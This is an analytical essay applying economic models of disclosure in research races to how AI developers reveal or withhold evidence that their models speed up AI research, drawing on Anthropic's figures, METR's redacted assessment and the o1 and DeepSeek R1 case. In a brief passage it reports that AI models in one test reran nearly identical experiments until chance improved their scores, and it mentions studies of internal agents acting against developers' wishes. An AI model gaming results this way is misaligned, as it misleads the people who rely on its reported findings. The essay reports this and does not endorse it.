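# Strategic disclosure of intermediate results in research races, applied to AI developers

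## Research races, intermediate results and what can be disclosed about them

In a research race, several firms work towards the same innovation, and a firm gains more if it is the first or only one to achieve it. Most races have several stages, and a firm that finishes an early stage ahead of its rivals has to decide what to disclose. It can publish the result, announce that it has one without explaining it, or keep quiet. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, mostly with patents and manufactured products in mind. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because their own models do a growing part of the research behind the next ones.

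### A race in two stages

Suppose two firms want to sell a vaccine made with messenger RNA, a fragile molecule that carries instructions into the body's cells. Each firm must find a way to protect the molecule in the bloodstream before it can develop the vaccine, and the first firm to finish takes the whole market.

The protective method is an intermediate result: progress made partway through a race that is worth little alone but brings the final innovation closer. The firm that has it is the leader, and the firm without it is the follower. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) introduced the standard model of this kind of race, with two firms, two equally hard stages and one prize. Each firm decides how hard to work and values its position by reasoning backwards from the finish.

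For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, a success at either stage costs at least 40 on average, and interest is ignored. If both firms reach the second stage, they will together spend at least 40 before one succeeds, leaving at most 60 to share, or 30 each. A follower still at the first stage would therefore have to spend at least 40 to reach a position worth at most 30, so it drops out. The leader can then expect up to 60 from the second stage, which is why both firms were willing to start. With a larger prize or lower fixed costs, the follower may stay in. Grossman and Shapiro show that the leader then spends more on research than the follower, and that both spend more if the follower draws level. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes a similar pattern, in which firms compete hard while they are nearly even and the others drop out once one is far enough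 ahead.

In Grossman and Shapiro's model, each firm can see whether the other has finished the first stage, so there is nothing to disclose. They mention the more realistic case, in which firms learn of a rival's progress late, but set it aside as too complex. When progress is private, the follower acts on its beliefs about the leader's progress, which the leader can change by disclosing results. If the follower learns that the leader has succeeded, it may decide that the race is no longer worth funding and become less willing to continue, which is the deterrence effect. The disclosure may also contain something the follower can use to catch up, which is the knowledge spillover. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, models the tension between these two effects.

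### What a rival learns from silence

Suppose a leader wants to look strong and can prove its progress without any downside. If its results are excellent, it will prove them. The follower will then take silence to mean that the results are less than excellent, so a leader with merely good results has reason to prove those too. The same reasoning repeats until only firms with the worst results stay silent, which economists call unravelling. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), unravelling stops partway if disclosure has a downside for the firm or if the audience cannot tell whether a silent firm has any information. Research races usually meet both conditions, because the spillover from disclosure hurts the leader and a silent firm may have found nothing yet.

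People are worse at inferring bad news from silence than disclosure theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders held private information and chose whether to reveal it. Senders mostly revealed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Firms that have watched each other for years probably do better, though they have little experience to draw on when an advance is of a new kind.

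How much a firm should infer from a rival's silence depends on whether the rival would have announced a success. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study a race whose first stage may be impossible, and their formulas can be used to compare the two cases. Suppose a firm initially sees a 50% chance that the stage can be solved, and that if it can, each firm succeeds at a rate of one half per year. After a year of its own failures, the firm should lower its estimate to about 38%. If it also knows that its rival would have announced a success at once, the rival's silence lowers the estimate further, to 27%. If the rival would have hidden a success, the firm can infer only that the rival has not yet finished the whole race. With a second stage that takes four years on average, this lowers the estimate only slightly, to about 37%.

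How the follower interprets silence depends on the leader's strategy, and the leader's best strategy depends on how the follower interprets silence. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no firm gains by changing only its own strategy. In Song and Zhao's equilibrium, a firm that solves the first stage early announces it, and a firm that solves it later hides it, hoping its rival will soon give up.

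### Existence, size, output and method

So far disclosure has looked like a single act, but the vaccine firm can reveal quite different things about its protective method.

A disclosure can tell a follower that the problem has a solution without revealing the method. The firm in the calculation above would then raise its estimate that a solution exists from 27% to 100%, which may lead it to double a laboratory's budget instead of closing the laboratory. Song and Zhao report that in Choi's 1991 model, one firm's visible success always helps the other for this reason.

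The leading developer can reveal the size of its advance, for instance that its method cuts the expected development time from four years to two. The follower can then judge how far behind it is and whether to move people onto the same problem. A large advance also narrows the follower's search a little, because small refinements of known techniques are unlikely to explain it.

Output is what the advance has produced, such as trial data, a candidate vaccine or a sample. Disclosing it gives the follower a target to measure its own work against and, if it is a sample, something to take apart. Disclosing the method, meaning the recipe and the process, can let the follower skip most of the first stage, if patents and its own skill allow.

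Each of the four normally helps a rival more than the one before it, but not always. If the main doubt is whether something can be done at all, learning that it has been done may give the follower most of what it needs. A full recipe is of little use to a firm that lacks the equipment to follow it. The leader also cannot always reveal just one of the four. Rivals will not be persuaded by a claim that a firm could make just as easily without the advance, and the natural way to prove that an advance exists is to show what it has produced. As Gill points out, the spillover therefore depends partly on how much detail a firm must release before its rival will believe it.

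### AI that speeds up AI research

Developing an AI model consists of choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and preparing data), running them and analysing the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) uses this breakdown and defines the automation of AI research as using AI to carry out parts of it. This ranges from a program that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants from leading AI companies and elsewhere agreed that these companies already use their best models, often before public release, to help build better ones. One company employee there described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made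 alone.

In the terms of the vaccine race, a model that is good at research is an intermediate result. The prize is the customers, revenue and influence that go to whoever has the most capable system. Faster research brings a better model closer, but it earns none of the prize until it has produced that model. An AI developer's research automation lead is its advantage over its rivals in how much its own systems speed up its research.

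The vaccine race differs from AI development in one way, because nobody in it could start the second stage without completing the first. An AI developer without good research automation can still build its next model, only more slowly. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models this second kind of race, in which firms can develop a product with an old technology or put resources into finding a new one that makes development faster.

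AI R&D is still only partly automated. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could independently invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Even so, partial automation can greatly speed up a company's overall progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic has recently progressed roughly twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the increase to AI.

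Research automation also differs from a classic laboratory finding because the developer can reuse it on every later step. Suppose each new model takes six months. A one-off finding that lets a developer skip one round creates a lead of six months, which then stays constant. A tool that shortens every round to four months creates a lead of two months after one round, six months after three and a year after six. The lead grows faster if each new model is also a better research tool, and more slowly if some part of the work resists automation and limits the speed of the rest, a possibility that Toner and colleagues take seriously. Reuse also makes a leak more damaging, since a rival that learns the method benefits in every later round too.

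The other difference is that a research automation lead is partly visible in the products it helps to build. A vaccine firm can keep its protective method in the laboratory for years, but an AI developer that sells access to its models lets anyone test them, and unusually fast improvement from one release to the next is a sign of unusually fast research. Rivals can estimate the size of the lead from public releases, but the evidence arrives late and they learn little about the method. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, includes a lag between when a firm has a capability and when others can observe it. A developer can lengthen that lag by keeping its best model for internal use. Rivals also can't tell what caused a jump in test scores from the scores alone, because more computing power or a good human idea could have produced the same jump.

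An AI developer can still choose whether to disclose that its models do research, how much they speed it up, what they have produced, or how it trains and organises them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that even details of which model family a company uses internally could reveal its strategy, and suggests giving them to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Anthropic distinguished between the size of the speed-up and the methods behind it when it let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence for them.

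### The basic trade-off

A version of Kim and Poggi's race shows what is at stake in these choices. Developers A and B compete for a prize of 100, and each spends 5 a year while the race lasts. A developer needs four years on average with ordinary methods and two with strong research automation. Each developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its expected costs until the race ends. If neither has the automation, each expects 40. Now A acquires it in secret. B could leave the race and put its staff on another project worth 30, an option added here because Kim and Poggi assume that firms always want to stay in. B thinks it unlikely that A has the automation, so it stays in the race if it hears nothing. B cannot develop the automation unaided, an assumption that keeps the calculations short.

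| What B learns from A | B's average time to finish | B's choice | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | Stays | 60 | 27 |
| Existence and size, with no useful hint | 4 years | Leaves | 90 | 30 |
| Enough to speed up somewhat | 3 years | Stays | 54 | 34 |
| The full method | 2 years | Stays | 45 | 45 |

Disclosure is the best move for A if it discourages B without helping it, but a mistake if it helps B enough to keep it in the race. A little help is enough, since B stays if A's news cuts B's expected time from four years to less than three and a half.

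Outsiders' reactions can change whether a company should announce a result. Investors may pay more for shares in a company that is visibly ahead, researchers may prefer to work there, and customers may wait for its next product. In the third row, A loses 6 by speaking instead of keeping quiet, so it should speak if the announcement brings in money or talent worth more than 6.

B might also borrow more and work harder instead of leaving or carrying on as before, which would make disclosure worse for A than in the table. B also has good reason to doubt what A tells it. Even without any automation, A would gain from a false claim that B believed, because B would leave the race and A could expect 80 instead of 40. A therefore has to show B some evidence, and any evidence it shows may shorten B's four years.

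## What AI developers have revealed and withheld about automated research

In 2026 Anthropic published several measurements of how much its Claude models contribute to its research. It also showed METR a large amount of internal data, but kept much of the most important evidence out of METR's published findings. OpenAI released mathematical results from a model that the public could not use. Rivals can learn more from some of these disclosures than from others, and some of the figures measure something narrower than they appear to.

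### Anthropic's figures from June and September

In June, Anthropic published a large set of figures in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to the essay, Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

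Anthropic's engineers also produce far more code than they used to. The typical engineer's daily amount of merged code in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2024 figure. (Elsewhere the essay gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025.) Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. An engineer who has Claude tidy up old software will merge many more lines without speeding up work on the next model much.

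Outsiders can still infer something about productivity from the figure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, assumed that new code matches old code in quality and verbosity. Under that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output in all the standard economic models Kwa tried. The gain is smaller if Claude uses more lines than a person to do the same job.

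Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without AI on the same kinds of projects. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

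*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains what the claim would mean if it held for the whole company. AI assistance would help Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely.

Other figures describe Claude's performance on fixed tests. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic cautions against taking it as the speed-up for a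 real training run.

Claude did less well when it had to judge what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A rival can conclude that people at Anthropic still played an important part in steering the research.

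In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. This measures research automation more closely than the share of code a model writes, because a model can write most of the code for a project that a person directs. The number depends on what counts as leading and on whether a small task counts as much as a large one. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. His forecast assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

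The June essay also reports that in April Claude produced more than 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic disclosed a little about how it organises the work. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes, and human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

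Anthropic described one research project from start to finish. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

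Anthropic published the June figures days after it filed to go public, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody outside the company had audited them. The timing alone does not show which audience Anthropic had in mind. Impressive figures are useful to a company about to sell shares, but the essay containing them also argued for making it possible to slow AI development everywhere.

### Two versions of the August risk report

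Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, including by automating research. In its February report, it argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate to establish it. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Much of the other evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

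The next report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. In the public version, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code and that AI had made its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much new information, some of it alarming, Anthropic had disclosed without being obliged to.

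METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic described its research as faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

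METR's objection is easy to see from a rival's position. "Not yet by a factor of 2" sets only an upper limit, so a rival could take it to mean anything from a modest gain to almost a doubling. "Roughly two" would also have set a lower limit. The public wording also left out Anthropic's doubt about the upper limit. A rival that relied on that wording could have underestimated Anthropic's lead, even though the statement agreed with the company's central estimate.

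The factor of two also matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its early-November filing for the share sale, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning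 threshold.

### METR's assessment in November

METR published its assessment of research speed at Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators did not request or receive access to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

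Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

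The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

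When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure may leave out some real progress.

The estimate also depends on models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models rules out that argument and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. METR could date the unreleased models because it knew when most Anthropic employees had gained access to them, information that a rival lacks if it sees only public releases.

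METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is now progressing at twice the old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that staff now use AI to test many ideas they would once have dropped because setting up a single one could take up to two days. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

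In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12 on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra explains why the estimate does not necessarily conflict with a doubling in the pace of overall progress. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently that power is used. If growth in computing power and gains in efficiency have each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

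Improving efficiency in turn takes both researchers and computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of each, so improving three times as fast with the same experiment compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, though Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Because anyone can repeat this calculation, Anthropic also allowed outsiders to estimate how much faster its researchers work when it let METR publish a rough figure for overall progress.

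Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details it took out might help competing developers move faster.

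A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the details others would need to test this finding are redacted.

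Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the information had commercial value and could show rival labs how to speed up their own work. METR reported the company's rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

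Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

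### Results from unreleased models

OpenAI made a different kind of disclosure in October, when it released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check the arguments without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, and rivals can try their own models on the same problems to see how far behind they are.

A start-up called Physical Superintelligence did something similar on a smaller scale with a non-public Anthropic model. According to Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June essay, its system proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system completed the proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

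Proofs are unusually good evidence for a developer that wants rivals to believe its claims without learning much from them. The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof without any information about the model's training, but no comparable program can check a claim that a company's research now goes twice as fast. METR needed years of benchmark scores and a judgement about causes to support that claim, and the details that would have made it most convincing were the ones Anthropic considered useful to competitors.

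A proof is weaker evidence of a lead in automating research, though. AI research depends on expensive experiments whose results can be hard to interpret, so a model that excels at mathematics may add much less to it. The models in Owen and Bye's test, for instance, fell far short of the human training technique. OpenAI has also announced a timetable for building an automated researcher, but this reveals only the company's plans.

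Google and Meta have also let outsiders study how they use AI internally. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Taking part confirms to rivals that a company uses such agents, but not how much the agents speed up its research.

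### Is the size public and the method secret?

Developers may not follow a simple rule of publishing the size of a research automation lead and keeping the method secret. The table sorts the main disclosures by what they reveal and shows how far an outsider can check them.

| Disclosure | What it reveals | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Existence, and a rough hint of size | Anthropic's own count |
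| Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work | Existence and size | Anthropic's own measurement |
| Staff feel 4 times, later 12 times, as productive | Size | Self-reports |
| Overall progress is about twice as fast | Size | METR examined it, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Claude agents completed a safety research project | Output and some of the method | Anthropic published the experiment |
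| OpenAI's model wrote 722 manuscripts | Existence and output | Mathematicians can check the arguments |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks | Detailed size and method | Not public |

The description fits METR's assessment as a whole, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress, which are figures about size that Anthropic withheld. Detailed figures can reveal part of the method. If a developer announces that its research is twice as fast, a rival learns that a large gain is possible. If the developer adds that nearly all the gain came from automating the preparation of training data, the rival also learns where to put its people. METR's public assessment contains no figures for the individual stages of model training.

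In August Anthropic also kept its central estimate of the overall speed-up private and gave only an upper limit. According to Mowshowitz, the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and METR's estimate of about two followed in November. Anthropic seems to have delayed this information rather than withheld it permanently. Even a three-month delay can matter in a race, because a rival may have to decide on its budget and staffing before the figure comes out.

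Some of the method is public as well. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a rival can buy a version of the tool that writes most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic has also described its automated code review. A rival that read about the safety project could organise its own research agents in a similar way and give them a different problem. In June Anthropic named human code review as a bottleneck, but in November it redacted METR's details about bottlenecks. The November details may have been more specific, but nobody outside can tell.

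The level of detail is therefore a better predictor of what Anthropic published than whether a fact concerns size or method. Anthropic has published broad facts of both kinds but has mostly withheld details that could direct a rival's work. This fits its stated reason for the redactions, but it does not prove that the company weighed the benefit of impressing rivals against the risk of helping them. Its policy contains a threshold for overall speed, so it has to estimate that figure regardless of how rivals might use it. A company that wants to sell shares must also tell investors about important risks, and most firms routinely keep technical details confidential. Nearly all of the detailed figures concern Anthropic, and a developer further ahead or behind might make different choices about what to publish.

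## How much a rival gains from learning of an AI developer's lead

For a developer, the main drawback of disclosing an advance is the knowledge spillover, which Gill's model takes as given. One can measure the spillover by the time it saves a rival. Suppose, as before, that AI tools cut the leader's time for each new model from six months to four, while the rival still needs six. In a year the leader does what would take the rival eighteen months, so each month of having the tools to itself adds half a month to its lead. A disclosure that lets the rival copy the tools two months sooner therefore reduces the lead by one month. If the tools double the speed of research, the same disclosure reduces the lead by two months.

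### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. The public could use only a preliminary version, o1-preview, which solved 45%.

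OpenAI also outlined its method. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This had taught o1 to make better use of its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Two graphs showed o1's accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for this training or let the model think longer.

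The announcement left out the training data, the details of the algorithm and all but a few examples of the raw chains of thought. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's reasons for this included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring the model. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on o1's reasoning. Users who asked o1 about its thinking risked a ban, according to Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024).

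The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1's results in September. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, slightly more than o1. It scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with the 77.3% OpenAI had reported for o1. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little, but R1 roughly matched o1's announced results.

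DeepSeek published its fairly simple training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The model writes sixteen answers to the same question, and a program checks which are correct. Training then makes the answers that did better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek first applied this method to a general-purpose model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the AIME math exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to write longer chains of thought and check its own work.

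It is hard to tell how much of this DeepSeek owed to OpenAI. DeepSeek researchers had published the algorithm early in 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI heard of o1, and the company had itself built the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. It might well have tried the same thing on a large scale anyway. DeepSeek could learn from OpenAI that the approach worked and kept improving with more computing power.

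Learning that a competitor has made an idea work can save a rival a lot of time. Suppose a rival uses a tenth of its experimental computing power on an unproven idea, and at that rate would need a year to make it work. After a competitor demonstrates the idea, the rival raises that share to half. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Cotra's formula, the work goes about 2.2 times as fast and takes a little over five months.

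OpenAI's announcement saved DeepSeek nearly eight months if DeepSeek would otherwise have needed a year from September, but only about three weeks if it would have needed five months. The 130 days DeepSeek took are consistent with either case. They also reflect more than the news that the advance existed, because OpenAI revealed its size and the outline of its method at the same time.

A developer that announced today that its models do research would probably save its main rivals almost no time, because they already use their own models this way. News of a particular milestone could still be valuable to them. For example, a rival might move many more people onto automated research if it learned that a competitor's AI could make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

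### What size and output add

Learning the size of a developer's advance can change a rival's plans. Suppose a company assigns a tenth of its researchers to building better AI research tools for six months, and so loses 0.6 months of its normal research. If the tools make research 10% faster, the company needs another six months to recover the loss. If they double its speed, it needs only 18 days. A rival that had expected the smaller gain could change its plans as soon as it saw good evidence for the larger one. A rival that had already made automated research a priority, as OpenAI has, would learn less, though the evidence might spare it a few weeks of internal argument.

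How much a rival gains from a developer's output depends largely on whether the rival can train a model on it. Another model can learn to imitate a chain of thought but gains little from a finished proof. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek passed R1's reasoning ability on to several smaller models, which then outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models. OpenAI therefore had good commercial reasons to hide o1's chain of thought while letting people use its answers.

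In automated research, the full record of an AI agent's project, including its failed experiments and changes of plan, is the equivalent of a chain of thought. A developer that publishes only the finished result reveals much less to rivals, but the result is harder to check because reviewers can't see how many attempts the agent discarded.

### Knowing the method

Owen and Bye's test gives some idea of how much a method is worth to someone who does not have it. The technique they chose, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

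On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its technique slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to the 15% mentioned earlier. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in their training data, did better but didn't match the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

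We would expect this result if knowing a method saves a lot of work, but it is not proof. The newer models were also stronger, so they might have beaten Sol and Fable 5 without having seen the paper. The test covers only one technique and a handful of models. Comparing the same model with and without the paper is fairer, and Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text in a separate experiment. It still fell short of the score in the original paper. They concluded that AI models have trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

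A rival company has experienced engineers, who should get more out of a paper than Fable 5 did. They would also have to check the work of any AI agents they used, because both Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores. But researchers write papers so that others can reproduce their work, while a developer that mentions a method in passing will usually leave out the settings and failed attempts that a rival needs. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest that the company considers even fairly general details worth protecting.

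### How quickly followers catch up

A disclosure cannot save a rival more time than the rival would otherwise need to catch up. The best public evidence on that time comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each one with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high, and counts the days between them. The public can use closed models only through the developer's own service.

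On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of general capability, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in some areas, including cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, puts the lag at six to seven months for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

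The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, deliberately or not, in which case the shorter lags understate how far behind the followers are.

None of these figures measures copying, because Moonshot's lag would be the same whether it reached its score by imitating Anthropic, by doing its own research or by some mixture of the two. The lags can put rough limits on how long copying takes, but whether a limit is an upper or a lower one depends on the rival.

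The lag is probably an upper limit on the time a rival as well equipped as the leader would need to catch up. Most developers of open-weight models have less computing power than OpenAI or Google, which should be able to copy an advance faster. A developer can also catch up before it releases its weights. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. But it had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it needed at most 52 days to reach that level.

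A company that started work only when it heard of an advance would take at least as long as the lag to catch up, because Moonshot was surely working on its next model long before Anthropic released the one it matched. The leader's advantage may also be longer than the lag because, as Raschka notes, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

These lags are between models, but a research automation lead is about how a company does its research. If automation depends mainly on having a good model, a follower four months behind will have today's best research assistant in four months. Publishing the whole method could save that follower at most four months, which would shorten the leader's lead in the opening example by up to two months. If automation also depends on internal software and working habits that take years to build, the follower would need longer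 on its own, and full disclosure could save it more time.

### What rivals learn without an announcement

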